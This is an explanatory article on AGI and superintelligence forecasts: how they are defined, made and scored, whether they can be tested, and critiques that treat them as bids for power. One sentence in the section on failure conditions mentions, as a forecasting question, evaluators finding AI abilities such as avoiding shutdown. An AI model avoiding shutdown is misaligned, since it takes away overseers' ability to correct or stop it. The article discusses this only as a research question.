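# Forecasts of AGI and superintelligence: whether they are testable predictions, and how they shape policy and attention

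## What is being forecast and how forecasts are made

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are estimates of when, if ever, AI will be able to do most or all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. Forecasts of superintelligence are about a later stage, when AI far exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive field. Academic researchers, forecasting organizations and the heads of AI companies publish such estimates, and governments and investors act on them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that expert forecasts had shifted over five years from the middle of the century toward the near term.

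People disagree about how to regard these forecasts. Some treat them as ordinary empirical claims that events will confirm or refute. Others see them as bids for money and authority, or think the target is too vague to forecast. Some planners value the forecasts whether or not they come true. All of these people use the same few terms, but often with different meanings.

### The targets

There is no agreed definition of AGI. OpenAI's founding charter defines it as systems that can perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, but does not specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, sets a much stricter test. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each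 primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labor. According to Sarma and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead used a model of human cognition from psychology, adapted psychologists' tests for each of its ten domains, and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of the level of a well-educated adult.

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest series of surveys of AI researchers, which uses the terms "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and "full automation of labor" instead of AGI. According to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" includes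 physical ones, so HLMI is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same name for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar, so HLMI forecasts from different surveys may refer to different events.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Modelers often quantify this change, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

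Forecasters of superintelligence usually set out several milestones leading to it, because they expect AI to speed up its own development. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, starts with the automated coder, a milestone reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Next comes the superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this roughly at the point where a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. After that comes "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. An intelligence explosion occurs if AI's contribution to AI research makes its abilities rise very fast.

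### Capability, use and a changed society

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasts often treat as one. First, a system with the forecast capability is built, and it probably exists only inside the company that built it. Then firms put the capability into widely used products and workflows. Finally, the effects become measurable in productivity, labor markets or national security. AI researchers typically forecast the capability, while economists forecast the economic effects, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

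How long the gaps last is uncertain. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself.

The standard definitions sit at different points along this path. HLMI refers only to capability. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, quotes the instruction given with the question: "Think feasibility, not adoption." The Forecasting Research Institute's test is closer to actual use, since the system has to be on sale and within a cost limit. Transformative AI means a changed society. The survey question on full automation of labor concerns only whether people could build the machines, although Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

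### Forecasts, scenarios and goals

A forecast gives the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. To check it later, people also need resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether the event happened. Many prominent statements lack at least one of these parts. In January 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AGI would "probably" arrive during Donald Trump's second term, but he gave no numerical probability or definition of AGI. In December 2024, Elon Musk put the probability that AI exceeds the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at "~100%", but named no test for it. The Forecasting Research Institute collected both remarks to compare them with its experts' answers.

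A scenario sets out one path in detail, though its authors may well think that exact path unlikely. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows AI from the systems of 2025 through the automation of AI research to superintelligence. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of the co-authors, explains the choice of year. During the project, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion (the date it was as likely to come before as after) slipped from 2027 to 2028, but 2027 remained the single most likely year. Other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the post suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is "a recommendation, not a prediction", according to the AI Futures Project. In it, the American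 and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040; it would otherwise have come in 2030.

A goal is what an organization says it will try to build. FutureHouse, a nonprofit, has adopted an "AI Scientist" as its development target, which does not imply any particular probability of success. Company leaders' goals are harder to distinguish from their forecasts because the leaders present both together.

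### How the methods produce dates

**Surveys.** AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, in 2023 the group wrote to around 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues, and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on risk, it paid respondents and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It also randomly assigned variants of many questions to test the effect of phrasing, which changes the answers considerably.

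Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for a milestone to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give their probabilities for three fixed dates. For HLMI in 2023, the median answers in the first format were 5, 20 and 50 years. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the probabilities across people for each year, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, this method gives 2047 for HLMI.

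Turning survey answers into a single date involves choices. Adamczewski points out that the usual curve, a gamma distribution, has two parameters and so cannot always pass through three points. Pooling the answers on HLMI with those on full automation, and taking the median across people instead of the mean that earlier analysts used, gave a 50% date of 2073. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, and recommends reporting a range of dates along with the spread of opinion. AI Impacts published the latest report in the series, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, in September 2026. It covers the 2024 survey.

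In a forecasting panel, the same people answer questions repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025, with monthly rounds planned over several years. At launch it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also had 60 superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in past forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Panelists explain their reasoning in writing, and some questions resolve early enough for the institute to check who is accurate.

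AGI offers no such early check, so LEAP uses the panel's own future opinion as the test. Participants estimate the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which this happens if it does. In the round of April and May 2026 the median expert gave 80% and, on that condition, 2050. Multiplying the two puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%. The date with an unconditional 50% chance falls later, somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is approximate, because the medians come from separate questions.)

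Answers of this kind are easy to misreport. The institute first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI progress scenario by 2030. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of panelists would call that scenario the closest match to reality, and the institute corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP* after readers criticized it.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, pools probabilities from a large number of volunteers and grades them with a formula, called a scoring rule, once the outcome is known. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. If a contract that pays one dollar sells for 30 cents, the implied chance of the event is about 30%. These prices are less reliable for distant events because traders have little reason to lock up money for decades. Both methods need an exact test of whether the event has occurred. The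 Metaculus question on AGI has four conditions, including general robotic ability. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that this test is too strict, because robotics lags behind, and also too lax, because a system could pass without being able to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas.

**Trend extrapolation** fits a line or curve to repeated measurements and extends it to a chosen threshold. One widely used measurement is the time horizon from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and it has doubled faster more recently. If a four-hour horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 32 hours in a year.

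The forecaster still has to judge how quickly the time horizon will keep doubling and how long a horizon the milestone requires. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years of work to one. These changes, together with newer data, moved the median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

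Other trends concern ordinary office work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on text-based tasks from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They extend the trend to project that by 2030 AI will complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient standard with 88% to 97% success. This forecast covers a defined set of tasks, and the capability it describes falls well short of any definition of AGI.

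**Models of computing power.** Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, *Biological Anchors*, started from estimates of the brain's computing capacity and projected when developers would have comparable resources. Its median forecast was around 2050. In 2023 Tom Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI takes over part of AI research, so the next advance comes sooner. The AI Futures Project similarly expresses each milestone as an amount of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

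The group first relied on METR's time horizon to estimate how much an automated coder would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives, company revenue and how much AI speeds up engineers. They preferred the speed-up measure. Because many inputs are uncertain, the model produces many possible trajectories, and the probability of reaching a milestone by a given date is the share of trajectories that reach it by then.

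**Written scenarios.** Scenario writers take their dates from the other methods and then work out, step by step, what companies, governments and the AI systems themselves would do. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the team wrote *AI 2027* because it knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through. Forecasters who give only a date can skip that work, but the detail a scenario adds is not further evidence for the date.

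### Current dates

Recent forecasts run from 2027 into the next century.

| Source | Month | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey (Sandkühler and colleagues) | October 2023 | HLMI: machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Same survey | October 2023 | Full automation of labor: machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
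| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (Sarma and colleagues) | January 2026 | AI at the level of Nobel laureates in multiple fields | Within one to two years |
| Metaculus (80,000 Hours) | February 2026 | AGI: four conditions, including robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI: most panelists agree that it exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) |
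| LEAP superforecasters (same round) | April–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Same update | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Several of these figures depend on conditions that people tend to omit when repeating them. The survey respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption. The AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the forecasters are calling for one.

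The forecasts in the table were also made at different times, with different information available. In early November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that outcome less than a 4% chance, and Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Every other forecast in the table predates METR's estimate, and some of these groups had already underestimated progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found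 that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected too little, while company leaders had expected slightly too much.

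## The view that these forecasts are testable claims

Comparing forecasts with later progress makes sense only if some forecasts can turn out better than others. Kokotajlo, Lifland, the Forecasting Research Institute and the social scientist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave rise to the term "superforecaster", all treat AI forecasts this way. They consider a claim empirical if the person making it says in advance what would count for and against it. By that standard, "There is a 60% chance that most members of a named panel will agree by the end of 2030 that AGI exists" is an empirical claim, but "AGI will change everything" is not.

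Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to check. *AI 2027* takes the detailed approach. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) write that they had worked to fill the scenario with "concrete, falsifiable predictions", and they used the graded results to revise their own dates.

### One-time events

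Many people doubt that a probability means anything for a one-time event such as the first arrival of AGI. Tetlock answers them in 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, a 2019 podcast interview. He suggests grouping hundreds of events that intelligent people call unique, such as Brexit or a Greek exit from the eurozone, and checking how forecasters do across the whole set. He reports that the best forecasters were well calibrated, stayed so over time, and could distinguish 10 to 15 degrees of uncertainty. Nobody could have done this reliably if the events had nothing in common that a forecaster could learn from.

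A single event can refute a forecast only if the forecast gave a probability of 0% or 100%, because any probability in between allows for both outcomes. On the morning of the 2016 American presidential election, according to *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017), FiveThirtyEight put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 72%, the New York Times at 91%, the Huffington Post at 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium at 99%. Clinton lost, an outcome to which the four had given probabilities of 28%, 9%, 2% and 1%. Someone who had assumed that one of the four forecasts was right, and that each was equally likely to be, should have concluded from the result that FiveThirtyEight's had a 70% chance of being right and Princeton's 2.5%.

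### Scoring many forecasts

More questions provide more evidence about how good a forecaster is. One check is calibration, which means that about 70% of the events a forecaster gave a 70% chance should have happened. But calibration alone is too easy to achieve. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

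Scoring rules also reward forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. Let *p* be the stated probability, let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and average over *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = (1/N) Σ [o ln p + (1 − o) ln(1 − p)]

A lower Brier score is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Some tournaments use a version that doubles these scores. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* calculates that, on the doubled scale, someone who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32. Someone who is 93% confident and right 93% of the time scores about 0.13, close to the best superforecasters.

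The logarithmic score is never above zero, and values nearer zero are better. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and their average stays at minus infinity however accurate their later forecasts are.

Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is *q* but reports *p* expects a Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. Forecasters whose predictions are scored can therefore expect to do worse if they exaggerate.

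### Two forecasters and one date

Suppose forecaster A gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and forecaster B gives 15%. An observer thinks one of them has the right probability and initially considers them equally likely to be right.

If AGI does not arrive, trust in A falls to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.85), or 32%, because A gave that outcome a 40% probability and B gave it 85%. If AGI does arrive, trust in A rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 80%.

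| By the end of 2030 | Brier score, A | Brier score, B | Log score, A | Log score, B | Trust in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI does not arrive | 0.36 | 0.02 | −0.92 | −0.16 | 50% → 32% |
| AGI arrives | 0.16 | 0.72 | −0.51 | −1.90 | 50% → 80% |

So the date forecast is testable, but the test is slow and fairly weak. If AGI has not arrived after years of waiting, an observer should still give A about a one in three chance of having been right. When both forecasters give low probabilities, the observer learns even less from AGI not arriving. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* includes a 2022 forecast on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Trust in the experts would fall only from 50% to 48% if Bostrom does not affirm it, but would rise to 90%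 if he does.

More questions would help a great deal. If A and B disagreed this much on four independent questions and all four outcomes favored B, trust in A would fall below 5%. Earlier questions would help too. If A gives an 80% chance that some milestone is reached by the end of 2027, B gives 40%, and the milestone is missed, trust in A drops to 25% three years before the main question closes.

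### Intermediate predictions

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) makes the general case for such questions. The questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, and those that resolve quickly may have little to do with the long-run outcome. The paper proposes a mixed portfolio, including clusters of early indicators that correlate strongly with that outcome but only weakly with each other, so that each adds new information.

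They also suggest arranging questions in a "conditional tree", in which forecasters estimate how one event would change the probability of the next. In their example, annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045 has a 45% chance if AI scores above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, and a 10% chance if it does not. This makes the programming question more useful than asking whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series, which leaves the chance of such growth at 15% either way. They consider a question good if the probabilities differ widely between the two branches and forecasters agree closely within each branch.

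In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for questions whose answers would change forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, and turned the responses into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change their view. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The sample was tiny, and the popular questions were a weak comparison. Even the best of the 2030 questions provided less than 4% of the information that knowing the final answer would.

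In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", matching Nobel laureates in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed a test of this forecast in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025. The forecast fails if, at the start of July 2027, AI clearly cannot automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote white-collar jobs. Greenblatt read Anthropic's "we expect" as a probability of around 50% and put his own at 6%. An observer who initially trusted both equally would place 35% of their trust in Anthropic if the forecast failed and 89% if it came true.

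Because July 2027 was far off, Greenblatt also worked backward from it to what Anthropic should expect before then. AI would make the company's research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times as fast by June and about five times as fast by September. By December it would do virtually all of their work.

These milestones turned out to be hard to check. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's best estimate of the coding speed-up was a factor of two, which is behind Greenblatt's schedule. But responses to an April survey of Anthropic's own staff had averaged a factor of four, which is ahead of it. An experiment by METR had found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR thought those figures were too low. Anthropic also had not endorsed the schedule, so it could disown a missed milestone. An intermediate prediction is a much better test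 when the forecaster makes it personally and names the measurement in advance.

### The comparison with elections

The main objection to this view is that AGI forecasters, unlike election forecasters, have no past cases on which to test their methods, because AGI has never arrived. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024), for example, reports Brier scores and calibration for its models across presidential and Senate races from 2012 to 2022. Anyone can compare the polls used in such a model with the votes later cast. Even AGI forecasts produced by a model depend on someone's judgment about the crucial inputs.

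A forecaster's good record on other subjects may not make their forecasts about AI more credible. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then predicts that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the second prediction, because the subjects are too different for the skill to carry over. They accept that Tetlock's methods work in geopolitics, but argue that no past event is similar enough to human extinction from AI for those methods to work there.

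They also make an argument about very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives the true probability of every event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart by their scores would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic rule and a trillion with the Brier rule. This is a serious problem for extinction forecasts, where people disagree over whether the risk is 1% or one in a million. It matters much less for the dispute between A and B, whose probabilities are far from zero.

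Election forecasts also take a long time to test, so the contrast with them is smaller than it seems. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated that a forecaster who calls three-quarters of presidential elections correctly would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. Distinguishing a forecaster with 89% accuracy from one with 85% would take 2,588 years.

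Results from individual states add less than one might hope, because polling errors tend to go the same way everywhere. For *N* states in each of *T* elections, with a correlation *ρ* between the errors and a variance *σ*² for each, Grimmer and colleagues give the variance of measured accuracy as

σ²(1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ²ρ / T

Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of states would provide only as much information per election as two independent ones.

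The same arithmetic limits the forecasters' reply that intermediate predictions supply some of the missing tests. If AI progress is generally fast in a given year, scores on many benchmarks will beat expectations together, so fifty correct predictions may amount to only a few independent successes. Intermediate predictions are most useful for identifying forecasters who are wrong about the pace of progress, such as how quickly time horizons or revenues are growing. They do not show how long a time horizon AGI requires. That remains a matter of judgment, and two forecasters who agree on every measurement up to 2028 may still disagree about it.

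### When the view would fail

If two people bet on when AGI will arrive but define it differently, each can claim to have won. Conditions attached to a forecast can also leave the result in dispute. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. This separates technical questions from political ones, but if governments do slow it down, a missed date no longer counts against the forecasters. Unless they say beforehand how much of a slowdown cancels the forecast, people will argue about whether it still applies.

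Forecasts about the distant future may have no informative intermediate predictions. Karger and colleagues admit that "no one yet knows how fast predictive links will fade" as the horizon lengthens, and the evidence so far is discouraging for the most distant questions. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were skeptical. The participants spent eight weeks looking for questions, resolving by 2030, whose answers would most change their beliefs about the risk. One of the best questions, whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities such as avoiding shutdown, was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. In the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs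 about long-run risk.

Both results concern catastrophe, however. The two groups in the study barely disagreed about AI's long-run abilities, with the median skeptic giving a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 and the median worried participant giving 88%. Near-term evidence should be more useful for judging whether AGI will arrive by 2030 than for judging what it will do by 2100.

A forecaster who can keep moving the date never has to be wrong if people judge only the latest one. Forecasters can have good reasons to change their minds, and a test can distinguish honest updating from endless postponement. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) explains that a sound probability forecast should be a martingale, meaning that today's figure should equal the average of what the forecaster expects to say later. If someone's probability of AGI by 2030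 fell at nearly every update, the forecaster should have seen the pattern and lowered the figure sooner. The test has to use a fixed date, because a median naturally drifts later as years pass without AGI.

Kokotajlo's record of AGI forecasts is unusually complete. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. It then moved later, to 2028 in February 2025 and to December 2030 in January 2026, before the group shortened its forecasts again in response to new evidence. Because the dates moved in both directions, the record does not look like steady postponement. But Kokotajlo held the 2027 median for more than two years, so a fair score of these forecasts has to include it as well as the later dates.

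## The view that these forecasts are a means of gaining power

Some scholars and campaigners are less interested in whether AGI forecasts are accurate than in what forecasters gain when people believe them. One is James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, his December 2025 essay in *Noema*, describes the warnings of Sam Altman and Elon Musk as "politics masked as predictions". Both have said that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and both lead companies that are racing to build it. O'Sullivan sees a strategy in this. If people believe that a dangerous technology is inevitable, he argues, they will want experts to look after it, and the obvious experts are the people building it.

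### Where the idea came from

O'Sullivan starts with the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, where Cold War strategists planned for nuclear war and thought of intelligence as pure calculation. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good developed the idea of a machine that could improve its own design and would be the last invention humanity needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and a circle of enthusiasts later explored the implications through thought experiments, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the subject respectable. O'Sullivan complains that these writers paid little attention to how people were building AI, but concedes that they clarified questions about control that later proved useful.

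Dejan Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) gives a similar account, with more attention to science fiction. O'Sullivan credits John von Neumann with the idea of a technological "singularity", but Grba reports that von Neumann considered runaway machine intelligence in the 1940s and rejected it. Grba also objects that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would come about, which is hard to reconcile with O'Sullivan's description of Bostrom's book as a catalogue of routes to one.

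The term AGI dates from 1997, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of technology companies. OpenAI and others revived it in the 2010s, at first to describe their goal and later in their marketing.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the values behind the wish to build AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that its builders centralize power while using the language of "safety" to evade accountability. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents this thesis. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings or move beyond them, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

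In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Anuja Jaiswal (2025) describes how Gebru and Torres reached this conclusion. They read the writings of leading figures in AGI, investigative reports on the financial links between organizations, and histories of eugenics. They argue that eugenicists first developed transhumanism, that the same people turn up in several of the seven movements, and that members share a preoccupation with IQ and an expectation that AI will bring either paradise or doom. In Truthdig's public conversation *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says that "doomers" and "accelerationists" want much the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone.

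Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders may miss, but objects to Torres treating anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Yudkowsky, for example, wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Brennan thinks the real dispute with Torres is about facts, because people who expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy, and people who don't expect this will worry more about climate change.

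Brennan is right that the history cannot settle when AGI will arrive. It may explain why some people want to build AGI and find short timelines plausible, but what Good or Bostrom believed does not affect the length of an AI system's time horizon.

### What the forecasters gain

The most obvious gain is money, since a company that promises humanity's last invention can ask investors to overlook its losses. O'Sullivan treats authority as equally important. A company that warns of extinction can present itself as a responsible guardian, and its safety researchers help shield it from moral criticism. Ordinary regulation also seems trivial when compared with the risk of extinction.

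The forecasts also benefit people outside the AI companies. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Jon Lindsay, 2025) points to defense contractors and military procurement offices, which can promote expensive AI weapons by warning that China or Russia might reach superintelligence first. O'Sullivan adds universities, which open AI safety centers in the hope of industry funding, and young researchers who go where the money and prestige are.

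As evidence of the companies' motives, O'Sullivan cites the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Employees recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that it "was never about saving humanity". The episode doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the board's complaint was about Altman's candor, and employees who sincerely believed in the mission could still have wanted him to lead it. It does show that OpenAI's largest funder had more influence than the board, which was formally in charge.

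*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) suggests why promoters can benefit from AGI forecasts for so long. Ordinary hype fades when the product disappoints. In "deep hype", promoters promise to transform civilization at some indefinite date, so nobody can check the promise now. Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves examined promoters' statements and found nine areas of uncertainty, including what AGI is, what it will do, when it will come and how it will make money. A vague definition lets investors with different hopes back the same company, and a distant date postpones disappointment. This suits venture capitalists, who fund young companies long before they make a profit.

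This view fits some statements much better than others. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AGI could help people "colonize the galaxy", which nobody can test. But Belsunces Gonçalves also cites Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who in 2011 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. That forecast has a probability and a date, and the date is now close.

### How one future comes to seem inevitable

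O'Sullivan argues that repetition gives forecasts much of their force. Companies announce that AGI is near, and journalists present each new model as a step toward it. Investors and researchers then move to those companies, and governments avoid regulation for fear of hurting their own industry. Work on other kinds of AI loses staff and money, so the future the companies predicted begins to look like the only one possible. O'Sullivan calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". The predicted date, usually five to 20 years away, contributes to this because it is near enough to justify spending now but too distant for anyone to be held accountable for the forecast.

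Vocabulary also plays a part. People who debate how to "align" superhuman AI with human wishes have already accepted that it will exist and that the problem is technical. Talk of a race with China makes restraint look unpatriotic. AI Now recalls an earlier race in the 1980s, when fear of Japan helped persuade the Reagan administration to spend a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which failed to meet its goals.

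The forecasts can be a means of gaining power and still be true. If they attract enough money and talent to AGI research, they make AGI more likely to arrive.

Emilio Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looks for the same process in the companies' own words. Barkett borrows the term "sociotechnical imaginary" from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who used it for visions of a desirable future that a society shares and its institutions promote, such as national plans for nuclear power. The study covers two essays from the fall of 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about 1,000 words, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, of about 10,000, by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading that examines how wording and omissions support the position of the writer. After reading each essay separately, Barkett compared them and found four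 moves in both:

- **Self-exemption.** Amodei criticizes AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts a doubled human lifespan and cures for most mental illness.
- **Making AGI look like the natural course of history.** Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and puts the "Intelligence Age" next. Amodei writes that AI will take humanity more quickly to where it was already heading.
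- **Conceding risks without changing the conclusion.** Altman admits that the story will not be "entirely positive", and goes on in the same sentence to the tremendous benefits.
- **Implying that the company is indispensable.** Neither author discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company.

Rival companies have reasons to sound different, so Barkett concludes that the similarities come partly from the position the companies share. Barkett does not accuse either author of bad faith.

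Two essays are thin evidence for that conclusion. Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, so the companies' common background could account for much of the resemblance. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may also contribute, but does not compare these essays with any by people who don't run AI companies. The case for self-exemption in Altman's essay is especially weak, because Barkett's only example is the same sentence about risks, in which Altman does not disown prophecy. The study is more convincing on what the essays leave out. They describe at length what AGI might do for readers but include almost nothing about the commercial decisions behind it. Barkett did not study whether this persuades readers.

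### Which choices drop out of the debate

AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because its promised benefits can outweigh any present drawback. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed concerns about AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people are badly organized to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, building more data centers is the best hope because AGI may find a solution. AI Now replies that much of the problem is political, since designing a better energy source does not settle who will pay for it or where climate refugees will live.

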